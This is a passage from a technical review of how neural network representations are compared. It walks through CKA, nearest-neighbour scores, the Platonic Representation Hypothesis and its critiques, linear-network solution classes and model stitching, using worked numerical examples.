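| An input with itself | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Same *a*, different *b* | 4 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Same *b*, different *a* | 4 | −3 | 3 | −9 |
| Both different | 4 | −5 | −5 | 25 |

Every row already sums to zero, so centring changes nothing. The products add up to 4 × (25 − 9 − 9 + 25) = 128, and the squares add up to 272 for each network. CKA is therefore 128/272, or about 0.47.

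*Mutual nearest neighbours* ignores the sizes of the entries. For each input, an analyst lists the *k* closest other inputs in each network, calculates the share of each list that also appears in the other, and averages this share over all inputs. In U, the closest input to (1, 1) is (1, −1), which has the same *a*. In V, it is (−1, 1), which has the same *b*. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score for *k* = 1 is 0. For *k* = 2, the two lists for each input contain the same two inputs, so the score is 1. The same pair of networks can score 0, 0.47 or 1 depending on the measure and *k*, and much of the dispute over the hypothesis is about such choices.

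### The hypothesis and its original evidence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

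Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. The first is *task generality*. Each additional task rules out the representations that cannot support it, so fewer remain for a model that does many tasks. The second is *model capacity*. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to be able to reach it than a small one. The third is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits to their data. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with model size, which would keep a very large model from using its spare capacity on an elaborate solution of its own.

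They also worked out an idealised case in which convergence is guaranteed. A *contrastive* learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, its representation *f* satisfies

⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ = log [ *P*(*x*, *y*) / ( *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*) ) ] + constant

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every image corresponds to exactly one event in the world and every sentence does too. The probabilities for images then equal the probabilities for the events behind them, and so do the probabilities for sentences. A learner trained on images and a learner trained on text end up with the same similarity table.

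Huh and colleagues ran a small test of this idea with colours. They computed one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in photographs and others from language models, and all of them roughly matched the way people perceive colours. But real images and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture or the experience of a total solar eclipse in words. They expect two models to agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

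The first large experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. It grouped the models by their performance on a collection of other visual tasks, then measured mutual nearest neighbours within each group on photographs of places. Models in the better-performing groups had more similar representations.

To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model, and treated each pair as the same input. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, whose training includes captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training on image classification.

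The scores were low, reaching at most 0.16 with 1,024 image–caption pairs and *k* = 10. At that score, the best-matched models shared an average of 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours, whereas random lists would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Correcting for chance

A score means little until one knows what unrelated representations would get. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA when the inputs of one network are paired at random with those of the other:

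average chance CKA = √(*r*ᵤ*r*ᵥ) / (*m* − 1)

Here *r* is a network's effective number of dimensions. It equals the square of the sum of the diagonal entries in the network's centred table, divided by the sum of the squares of all the table's entries. For both U and V, *r* is 20²/272, or about 1.47, so the chance score is 1.47/3, or about 0.49. The score of 0.47, which seemed to indicate moderate agreement, is therefore slightly below chance. With mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is *k*/(*m* − 1), however many dimensions the networks have.

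Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which size alone can make models look more alike. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance when the number of inputs stays fixed. In the data of Huh and colleagues, the ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs of layers raises that score even when the representations are unrelated.

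Their correction works for any similarity score. The analyst shuffles which caption belongs to which image, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5 percent of these scores exceed. If the maximum possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

max( 0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ) )

where *s* is the original score. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the analyst repeats the whole search in every shuffle, so the threshold takes the search into account.

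Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 inputs. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which also depends on the whole arrangement, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. More capable language models therefore agreed more with the vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

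The researchers therefore proposed an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, in which networks are "converging to shared *local neighborhood relationships*". They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic version. Two networks with identical distances must also have identical neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

Shi and colleagues question whether calibration disproved the global trend. The layer pair with the highest chance score largely determines the threshold, even if a different pair produced the highest actual score. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the raw score, calibration can erase or reverse a trend without any change in how well the representations match. They tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model.

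| Language model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

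That verdict is fair, but it doesn't restore the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The results also depend on how the activations are processed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each representation to unit length. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours, both after subtracting chance. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping has no obvious connection to the hypothesis, yet omitting it reversed even the neighbour trend, which had held up well under calibration.

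### From a thousand inputs to fifteen million

In a collection of only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The collection might contain only a few other vehicles to match with a photograph of a car, so a vision model and a language model would pick the same neighbours for lack of alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both choices are sensible.

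In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of collection size by keeping the original 1,024 inputs as queries and searching for their neighbours in increasingly large collections, up to 15 million image–caption pairs. For the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. The lower scores are still far above chance, because the chance level also falls as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree regardless of the collection's size.

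More data does not always lower the score as it did between vision and language models. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language also stayed stable when *k* grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1 percent. So the two kinds of model agree about broad neighbourhoods but not close ones, which suggests that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was coarse.

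Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on up to 16,384 images. Their measurements agree with Koepke's, but they interpret the result differently. They argue that a larger collection at fixed *k* tests finer distinctions, so at least part of the collapse is a change of scale. From the smallest collection to the largest, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores between two vision models fell much more slowly, and scores between copies of Pythia trained from different seeds hardly fell. Networks that differ only in their seed can therefore match on close neighbours as well as distant ones.

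Some of the disagreement between images and text comes from the test itself, because one image can have many good captions and one caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added alternative captions for each image and alternative images for each caption, the mutual nearest-neighbour score fell, although the models had not changed. A modified score that groups the alternatives together stayed stable. They treat the drop as a flaw in the usual procedure, not as evidence about the models.

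Another possible explanation is that captions leave out too much. To test this, they used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language had reached 83 to 92 percent of its level between two vision models. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which correlates the rank order of all pairwise distances, had reached only 51 to 58 percent.

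CKA gives higher scores because a few directions with large variation dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each representation, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same modality agree on the weaker directions, so these are not noise. Vision and language models also agree on some fine distinctions. For images within a single ImageNet class, their agreement reached 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models, closer than for the ordering of all images together.

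The hypothesis also predicts that alignment will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models by fitting a line to the models in the original study and extending it to newer, stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average. Leaving out models with additional training for chat or reasoning did not improve the predictions. The trend partly continued on two older measures closer to plain next-word prediction, but recent models are approaching the maximum on these.

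The researchers improved the language model while holding the vision model fixed, so the vision model may have caused the agreement to level off. They found the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes it less likely that the vision model was simply too small, but nobody has repeated the test with vision and language models improving together.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect alignment to track performance closely. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of two-layer linear networks, each trained on its own noisy sample from the same source. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let *S* be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The correlation between the two networks' learned representations is

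*S* / ( *S* + 1/(α − 1) ) for α > 1
α*S* / ( *S* + 1/(1 − α) ) for α < 1

With signal and noise equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, 0.09 at α = 1.1, 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. More data first makes the networks less alike, then more alike. The correlation is lowest near the point where a network has just enough flexibility to fit every training example. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks on real data, and showed that networks with lower error on new inputs need not be better aligned. Cleaner data always increased alignment. Convergence with more data is therefore plausible well past that point, but it is not a general law.

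### Shared links and shared distances

The two measures Gröger compared differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The CKA trend could therefore have disappeared because networks differ in the overall arrangement of inputs, or because they share that arrangement but not the exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with a global measure that ignores distances and a local measure that includes them.

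You et al. use a global measure based on a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree on *m* inputs has *m* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, the score generally rose with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968. You et al. concluded that networks converge on global as well as local relations.

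Shi and colleagues point out that the correlation is so high because the global measure mostly repeats a local one. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models had in common. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs of models. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, so the evidence for global convergence in this sense is thin.

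The results on distance are stronger. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight

*w* = exp( −|log *d*ᵤ − log *d*ᵥ| / τ )

where *d*ᵤ and *d*ᵥ are the link's lengths in the two networks after normalisation, and τ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link keeps 91 percent of its weight at τ = 1, 39 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 percent of its unweighted value, and the tree score behaved almost identically. A stricter test must produce lower scores, so the fall alone proves little. But the tendency of larger models to score higher also weakened as the tolerance shrank, at both scales. You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text.

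Two networks might rank all the distances between inputs in the same order but scale them differently. If one compressed long distances more than the other, CKA would be lower, but every input would keep the same nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with the best order-preserving curve. The curve explained hardly more than the line did. Vision and language models differ in which inputs they place further apart, not only in how they scale the distances.

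### The case for convergence

Supporters can accept most of these measurements and still think the similarities matter more than the differences. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's authors, argued that science is a search for universals and that what models have in common explains more than how they differ. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors and co-wrote Koepke's paper, thinks they are wrong and considers the differences more informative. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) partly side with Isola, counting common representations across models among the regularities a future theory should explain.

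Scientific data allow a better test of whether models converge on something real, because researchers can check the representations against measured physical quantities. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues) examined eleven families of models on galaxy images from three sources, including the James Webb Space Telescope, and on spectra, which record a galaxy's light by wavelength. Most of the models had no training in astronomy, and none were fine-tuned for it. Simple probes estimated each galaxy's redshift, stellar mass and star formation rate from the representations.

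The probes were more accurate on larger models, and the models with more accurate probes also shared more neighbours. This was true even between images and spectra, which share almost no low-level patterns. CKA did not follow the same trend. Borrell and colleagues conclude that their results favour the Aristotelian version over the strict Platonic one. Their results are probably the best evidence that shared neighbourhoods reflect the world and not just how people write captions.

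Results in materials science are more mixed. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven separately trained models of the forces between atoms. After the researchers used reference points to map all seven into a common space, each showed the same organisation of the chemical elements, in line with the periodic table. But this mapping removes some of the differences between representations, and comparing them directly can give a different result. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Li and Walsh that found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in one model, Orb-v3, and those in several others, including MACE. Edamadaka and colleagues found that Orb-v3 and MACE align strongly when researchers average the representation over a whole structure. The averaging, the data or the choice of score might explain the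 conflict, but no one has yet compared the two methods on the same samples.

### The version that stands

The best-supported version of the hypothesis is a modest form of the Aristotelian one. Separately trained models, including models of images and of text, overlap far more than chance in which inputs they represent as broadly similar, and across the models in the original study, the more capable ones overlapped more. Vision and language models differ in which inputs are close neighbours and in the exact distances between them, and there is no good evidence that they are converging on a single representation. Whether their global arrangements are slowly becoming more alike remains unsettled. Koepke and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues had themselves seen only a weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbours instead.

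It is harder to defend the claim that representations converge on reality than the claim that they converge. *Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements but argues that the mathematics concerns only relations among inputs, and that the common structure may reflect how people use words and pictures together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also defends a common structure across modalities but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that the underlying events in Huh's idealised world are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

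*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers of mind call the *disjunction problem*. If a state occurs in response to two different things, correlation alone cannot determine which one it represents. This problem affects whole-layer scores as well as neuron matching. On the earlier training cases, for example, CKA between a network that encodes only *a* and one that encodes only *b* is exactly 1. The paper recommends analysing what a representation does in a task, which none of the measures above assesses.

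CKA, RSA, mutual nearest neighbours and spanning trees all depend only on how a layer arranges the inputs, so none of them measures the read-out. Two networks can therefore score perfectly and still make different decisions, as the earlier models that differ only in their read-outs do. Networks with a low score can also make identical decisions. If network U's read-out multiplies its two entries by ¼ and ½, and network V's multiplies its entries by ½ and ¼, both output (*a* + *b*)/2 and decide every case alike, although CKA between them is below chance.

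## Linear networks and stitched networks: whether similar representations imply the same function

Networks U and V, which make identical decisions from dissimilar representations, are ordinary *linear networks*, which only multiply their inputs by coefficients and add up the results. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every way a two-layer linear network can fit a training set as well as possible. They showed that two such networks can compute the same function without having similar representations, and that similar representations don't imply the same function. They also found a condition under which the training data determine how similar a network's representations of different inputs are. Other researchers have tried to test for a common function experimentally with *stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers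 of another. Stitching often works, but it can work even between networks that have very little in common.

### One function from many representations

A two-layer linear network computes

*h* = *W*₁*x*
*y* = *W*₂*h*

where *x* is the list of inputs, *h* is the representation, *y* is the list of outputs, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of coefficients (matrices). *W*₂ is the read-out. The whole network computes *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*, so its function depends only on the product of the two matrices. Now let *Q* be any square matrix that has an inverse, *Q*⁻¹. If an experimenter replaces *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, the representation changes from *h* to *Qh*, but

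(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

and every output stays the same.

The table gives three small networks whose inputs are the features *a* and *b*. The matrix *Q* that turns the plain network into the sheared one has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1).

| Network | Rows of *W*₁ | Representation | Rows of *W*₂ | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (*a*, *b*) | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* |
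| Sheared | (1, 0), (3, 1) | (*a*, 3*a* + *b*) | (−1, 1), (−5, 2) | 2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* |
| Swapped | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (*a*, *b*) | (1, 2), (2, 1) | *a* + 2*b*, 2*a* + *b* |

The plain and sheared networks have the same function, but their hidden layers can differ in how similarly they represent two inputs. For the input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and the input with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the plain network's representations are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The sheared network represents the same inputs as (1, 4) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. It still responds to them exactly as the plain network does, so the high similarity in its hidden layer doesn't mean that it hardly distinguishes them.

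The read-out coefficients are just as misleading. The first hidden unit carries *a* in both networks, and its coefficient for the first output is 2 in the plain network and −1 in the sheared one, but flipping *a* from −1 to +1 raises that output by 4 in both. A coefficient can therefore have both the wrong sign and the wrong size as a measure of how much an output relies on *a*.

To show how much freedom *Q* allows, Braun and colleagues used a network that had learned where various items belong in a hierarchy. They chose coefficients that left the network's function unchanged but arranged the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, into the outline of an elephant.

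### One representation, several functions

The swapped network keeps the plain network's *W*₁ and changes only the read-out, so the two hidden layers are identical. When *a* and *b* are equal, both networks give the same output, either (3, 3) or (−3, −3). But when *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the plain network outputs (1, −1) and the swapped network outputs (−1, 1). If the two outputs are scores for two candidate replies, the networks select different replies.

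### Four classes of solution

Many networks fit a given training set equally well, and Braun and colleagues sort them by which other quantity, if any, they minimize. *General linear solutions* only have to fit the data. *Least-squares solutions* also have the smallest sum of squared coefficients in the product *W*₂*W*₁. *Minimum representation-norm solutions* fit the data with the smallest total of squared hidden activity on the training inputs and squared read-out coefficients. *Minimum weight-norm solutions* fit the data with the smallest total of squared coefficients in the two layers.

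The last column of the next table applies their formulas to the original single-output task, in which *a* and *b* always agree in training.

| Class | Similarities between training inputs | Output when *a* = 1, *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Free | Any number |
| Least-squares | Free | 0 |
| Minimum representation-norm | Fixed by the data | Any number |
| Minimum weight-norm | Fixed by the data | 0 |

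The first two classes leave *Q* almost unrestricted, and their hidden layers may also carry information that the task does not need. Their similarities depend on which of the many solutions a network has, so Braun and colleagues call these representations *task-agnostic*. In the other two classes, the representations are *task-specific* because the hidden representation of the training inputs can vary only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the similarities unchanged.

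Two task-specific networks that compute the same function can still represent their inputs differently. In the hierarchy task, the similarities between representations in the minimum representation-norm solution followed the hierarchy, while those in the minimum weight-norm solution also reflected similarities among the raw inputs. The two classes of solution coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

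This complicates the usual comparisons. Braun and colleagues randomly varied simulated networks within a class while keeping their function fixed. RSA scores involving a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. When they used linear regression to predict one network's representation from another's, success depended mainly on the two networks' classes and only slightly on whether they had the same function.

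### What noise does to the representation

Braun and colleagues tried to explain why real networks often have representations that follow the structure of their task. Accuracy on new data, the first explanation they considered, does not require such representations. A network's outputs depend only on *W*₂*W*₁, so a network with a task-agnostic representation can be equally accurate.

Robustness to noise in the inputs fails for the same reason. Independent noise of variance σ² on each input adds an expected error of

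(σ²/2) × (sum of the squared entries of *W*₂*W*₁)

and *Q* has no effect on this quantity. Input noise favours the least-squares function. In the *a* and *b* task, that is the averaging model, because *p*² + *q*² is smallest at *p* = *q* = ½ when *p* + *q* = 1. So input noise can settle how a network weighs two features while leaving its representation free.

Noise in the parameters is different. A disturbance in the read-out matters more when the hidden activity is large, and a disturbance in the first layer matters more when the read-out coefficients are large. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to

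‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

plus a constant, where *X* contains all the training inputs and ‖ ‖² means the sum of squared entries. Over the four combinations of *a* and *b*, this comes to 8 + 10 = 18 for the plain network and 44 + 31 = 75 for the sheared one. The lowest possible value for their common function is 16. Only minimum representation-norm solutions reach the lowest value, so a network that is as robust as possible to parameter noise must have a task-specific representation.

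This gives important support to the view that convergence is informative. If training favours robustness to parameter noise, two networks trained on the same data should end up with the same representational similarities however they started, because the task requires it. Penalties on large weights encourage this robustness, and gradient descent may do so even without a penalty. The argument resembles Huh and colleagues' proposal that a simplicity bias is a cause of convergence, but it comes with a proof for linear networks. However, Braun and colleagues describe the preference for robustness as an inductive bias, not a general principle, so anyone who relies on it has to show that it applies.

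The result also works in only one direction, because different tasks can determine the same similarities. The plain and swapped functions have the same outputs in a different order, and the formula for the most robust representation does not depend on their order. In both cases, an input on which *a* and *b* agree has a squared length of 3, an input on which they conflict has a squared length of 1, and the two are perpendicular. Two networks could therefore be maximally robust, have the same similarities and still choose opposite replies.

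If the training data contain no conflicts, robustness to parameter noise determines how the network represents the training inputs but does not constrain its response to the difference between *a* and *b*. The third row of the table therefore allows any output.

### Beyond linear networks

No one has fully described the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues edited trained ones. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, then changed its parameters until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image.

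They also made edits that preserve the output for every possible image, such as adding hidden units that the read-out ignores or splitting one unit into two. As in the linear case, these edits did not change the test error, but most made the network more sensitive to parameter noise. The experiment shows that very different representations can support the same decisions in a nonlinear network, but not that training would produce them. The network already had a task-specific representation before the editing began.

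*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) is a small study of how much networks can differ after their representations converge. Truong and Phan trained five networks on MNIST from different seeds until they reached *neural collapse*, a state in which a network represents all images of a class almost identically and spaces the classes evenly. They rotated each network's representation to fit each of the others, applied the same rotation to its read-out, and recorded the average outputs for each digit. These averages were enough to identify the network that the read-out came from in all 20 pairings. The rotation left an error of about 13 percent, so differences in representation may have contributed to this result. Average outputs also don't show whether any two of the networks would classify an image differently.

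### How stitching works

Similarity scores ignore the read-out. Stitching seems to correct this by testing how well one network's late layers can use another network's representation. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network, the *sender*, to the late layers of another, the *receiver*, with a simple connector, usually a linear map. The experimenter trains only the connector, to maximize the joined network's accuracy, and then compares that accuracy with the receiver's own.

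In a linear network, the connector can undo *Q* by applying *Q*⁻¹, which joins the sheared network's first layer to the plain network's read-out without error. A connector that halves the first entry and doubles the second joins U to V, also without error, despite their low CKA.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced stitching to test whether different image classifiers capture the same visual information. The receiving network was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with an error rate of 43 percent. Swapping in the first layers of another ImageNet network without a trained connector raised the error above 99 percent. With a connector, replacing the first layer did not increase the error, and replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 50 percent. When the five layers came from a network trained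 to recognise places, the error was 65 percent. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) goes further and argues for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, over a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every good network is different inside. Stitching together networks trained from different seeds added at most 3 percentage points of error at any layer. Stitching a network trained without labels to one trained with labels added at most 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the extra error never exceeded 3 points.

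Bansal and colleagues had good reasons to read this as evidence of a common representation. Adding 1,000 random entries to a representation lowers CKA, but a connector can learn to discard them. A linear connector also seemed too simple to solve the task by itself. To check this, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the joined network performed badly, especially when the join was deep.

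But a successful stitch only shows that the receiver's read-out can work with the sender's representation. Stitching leaves out the sender's own read-out, so in the terms of Baker and colleagues, it tests whether information is usable but not whether the sender uses it. For example, the plain network can be stitched to the swapped network with a connector that changes nothing. The joined network then reproduces the swapped network's decisions perfectly, even though the plain network on its own would make the opposite ones.

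The two networks may not even have the same information. Suppose the sender encodes only *b* and the receiver decides by *a*. If *a* and *b* always agree in the data, the connector can supply *b* wherever the receiver expects *a*, and the joined network will make no errors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that training the connector with the usual classification loss is equivalent to minimising the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's. In the example, that amount is zero, because either feature predicts the label completely.

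### Stitching networks that have little in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built this example with real networks in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST images so that each digit always had its own colour, which meant that either the digit or the colour was enough to classify an image. One network had learned to use the digit and ignore colour, and another had learned to use colour and ignore the digit. When they joined the colour network to the digit network before the first of its main blocks of layers, accuracy reached 99.9 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for the digit network alone.

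That experiment follows the standard procedure, but the colour network's early layers may also have passed on the shape of the digit, which the receiver could then have used. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used images that contained only a colour. They then tested increasingly unlikely partners.

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's usual accuracy | Accuracy of the joined network |
|---|---|---|---|
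| Network trained on plain colours | Classifier of grey digits | 99.0% | 100% at every layer |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes of photograph | Classifier of ten birds by their song | 78.0% | 15.4% at the earliest join, 88.4% at the last |
| Random noise in 1,000 clusters | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 4.8% at the earliest join, 100% at the last three |
| ImageNet classifier | Classifier trained to ignore local texture | 60.2% | 58.4% at the earliest join, 74.3% at the last |
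| Classifier trained to ignore local texture | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 10.6% at the earliest join, 49.2% at the last |

The accuracies in the last two columns often refer to different tasks. For the second row, Smith and colleagues assigned each class of photograph to one of the birdsong classes, and the connector learned to route each photograph to the right output. The result does not mean that photographs help to identify birdsong. In the third row there was no sender. The researchers made up a random list of activations for each class, added some noise to produce many examples, and fed these to the connector.

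They could even stitch a network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that the joined network classified a 7 as an 8. This worked best in the later layers. A network that can tell 7 from 8 represents them differently, but the connector converted one representation into the other.

Smith and colleagues think the common factor is clustering. If the sender's activations form well-separated groups, a connector can succeed by mapping each group to a place where the receiver produces the desired output, regardless of what distinguishes the groups. When the researchers increased the noise around each cluster in an MNIST test, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent.

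A defender of stitching could object that Smith and colleagues, unlike Bansal and colleagues, trained and tested the connector in most of these experiments on a task the receiver never learned. They did this to exclude leaked information. Some of the results are also less surprising than they look. In the test with plain colours, an untrained sender did as well as the trained one, reaching 100 percent at every layer, so that success has more to do with how easy colours are to separate than with anything the sender learned. The birdsong stitch beat its baseline only at the last join. The failure in the table's last row shows that not everything can be stitched to everything else.

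The experiments undermine the inference from a successful stitch to shared information, even if stitching doesn't always mislead. The noise result alone is enough to do this, since noise contains no information about photographs. The experiments also undermine the idea that stitching can rank representations. Joining the plain-colour network to the digit network gave higher accuracy on coloured digits than the digit network had alone, and joining them the other way round gave higher accuracy than the plain-colour network had alone, so each representation would count as better than the other.

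### Repairs

One response is to derive what a similarity score implies about stitching. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved a bound for linear connectors. Let *R* be the receiver's own average squared error. Let *D* be the average squared error that remains after the best linear map from the sender's representation to the receiver's, which falls as the two become more aligned. Let κ be a limit on how steeply the receiver's later layers respond to changes in their input. Then

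error of the joined network ≤ *R* + κ²*D* + 2κ√(*DR*)

For example, if *R* = 0.04, *D* = 0.01 and κ = 2, the joined network's error is at most 0.16. If *D* = 0, its error is no higher than the receiver's own.

The bound justifies inferring successful stitching from aligned representations, but not the reverse. Insulla and colleagues note that networks may be similar in the stitching sense without being aligned. The bound also does not cover the sender's decisions. It limits only the average error, so if two features rarely conflict, the joined network could be wrong on every input where they do and still satisfy the bound.

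Insulla and colleagues also examined stitching just before a linear read-out. The lowest error the stitched network can reach there equals the lowest error that any linear read-out of the sender's representation can reach, regardless of the receiver. Stitching at the last layer therefore tests only the sender, which helps to explain why so many of Smith's pairings succeeded there.

Another repair, proposed by Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, is to train the connector without labels. The connector is trained to reproduce the receiver's normal activity on the same image, both at the join and in the layers after it, except for the final output. In one test, they stitched networks trained on ordinary photographs, but trained the connector on images with a small marker for each class. Neither network had seen these markers. Connectors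 trained on the labels relied on the markers and lost accuracy on ordinary images. Connectors trained without labels kept their accuracy better, though they also sometimes used the markers when the networks had little in common.

This makes it harder for a connector to learn its own solution. The method would not detect a connector that supplies *b* in place of *a* when the two always agree, because that connector reproduces the receiver's activity exactly. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity to check the method against.

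Their later work, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), addresses the failures that Smith and colleagues found. It adds a second requirement for a successful stitch, which is that if one network represents two inputs almost identically, the other should too. A sender that encodes only *b* gives the same representation to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while a receiver that encodes *a* separates them, so these two networks fail the test. The new requirement revealed differences between networks that ordinary stitching had missed.

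Of the three repairs, this one does the most to restore the link between stitching and common information, but it still doesn't determine how a network weights that information. The plain and swapped networks meet both requirements because their hidden layers are identical. They would meet them even if the experimenter moved the join to the final outputs, since a connector could swap the two scores.

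## One hundred fine-tunings of the same language model

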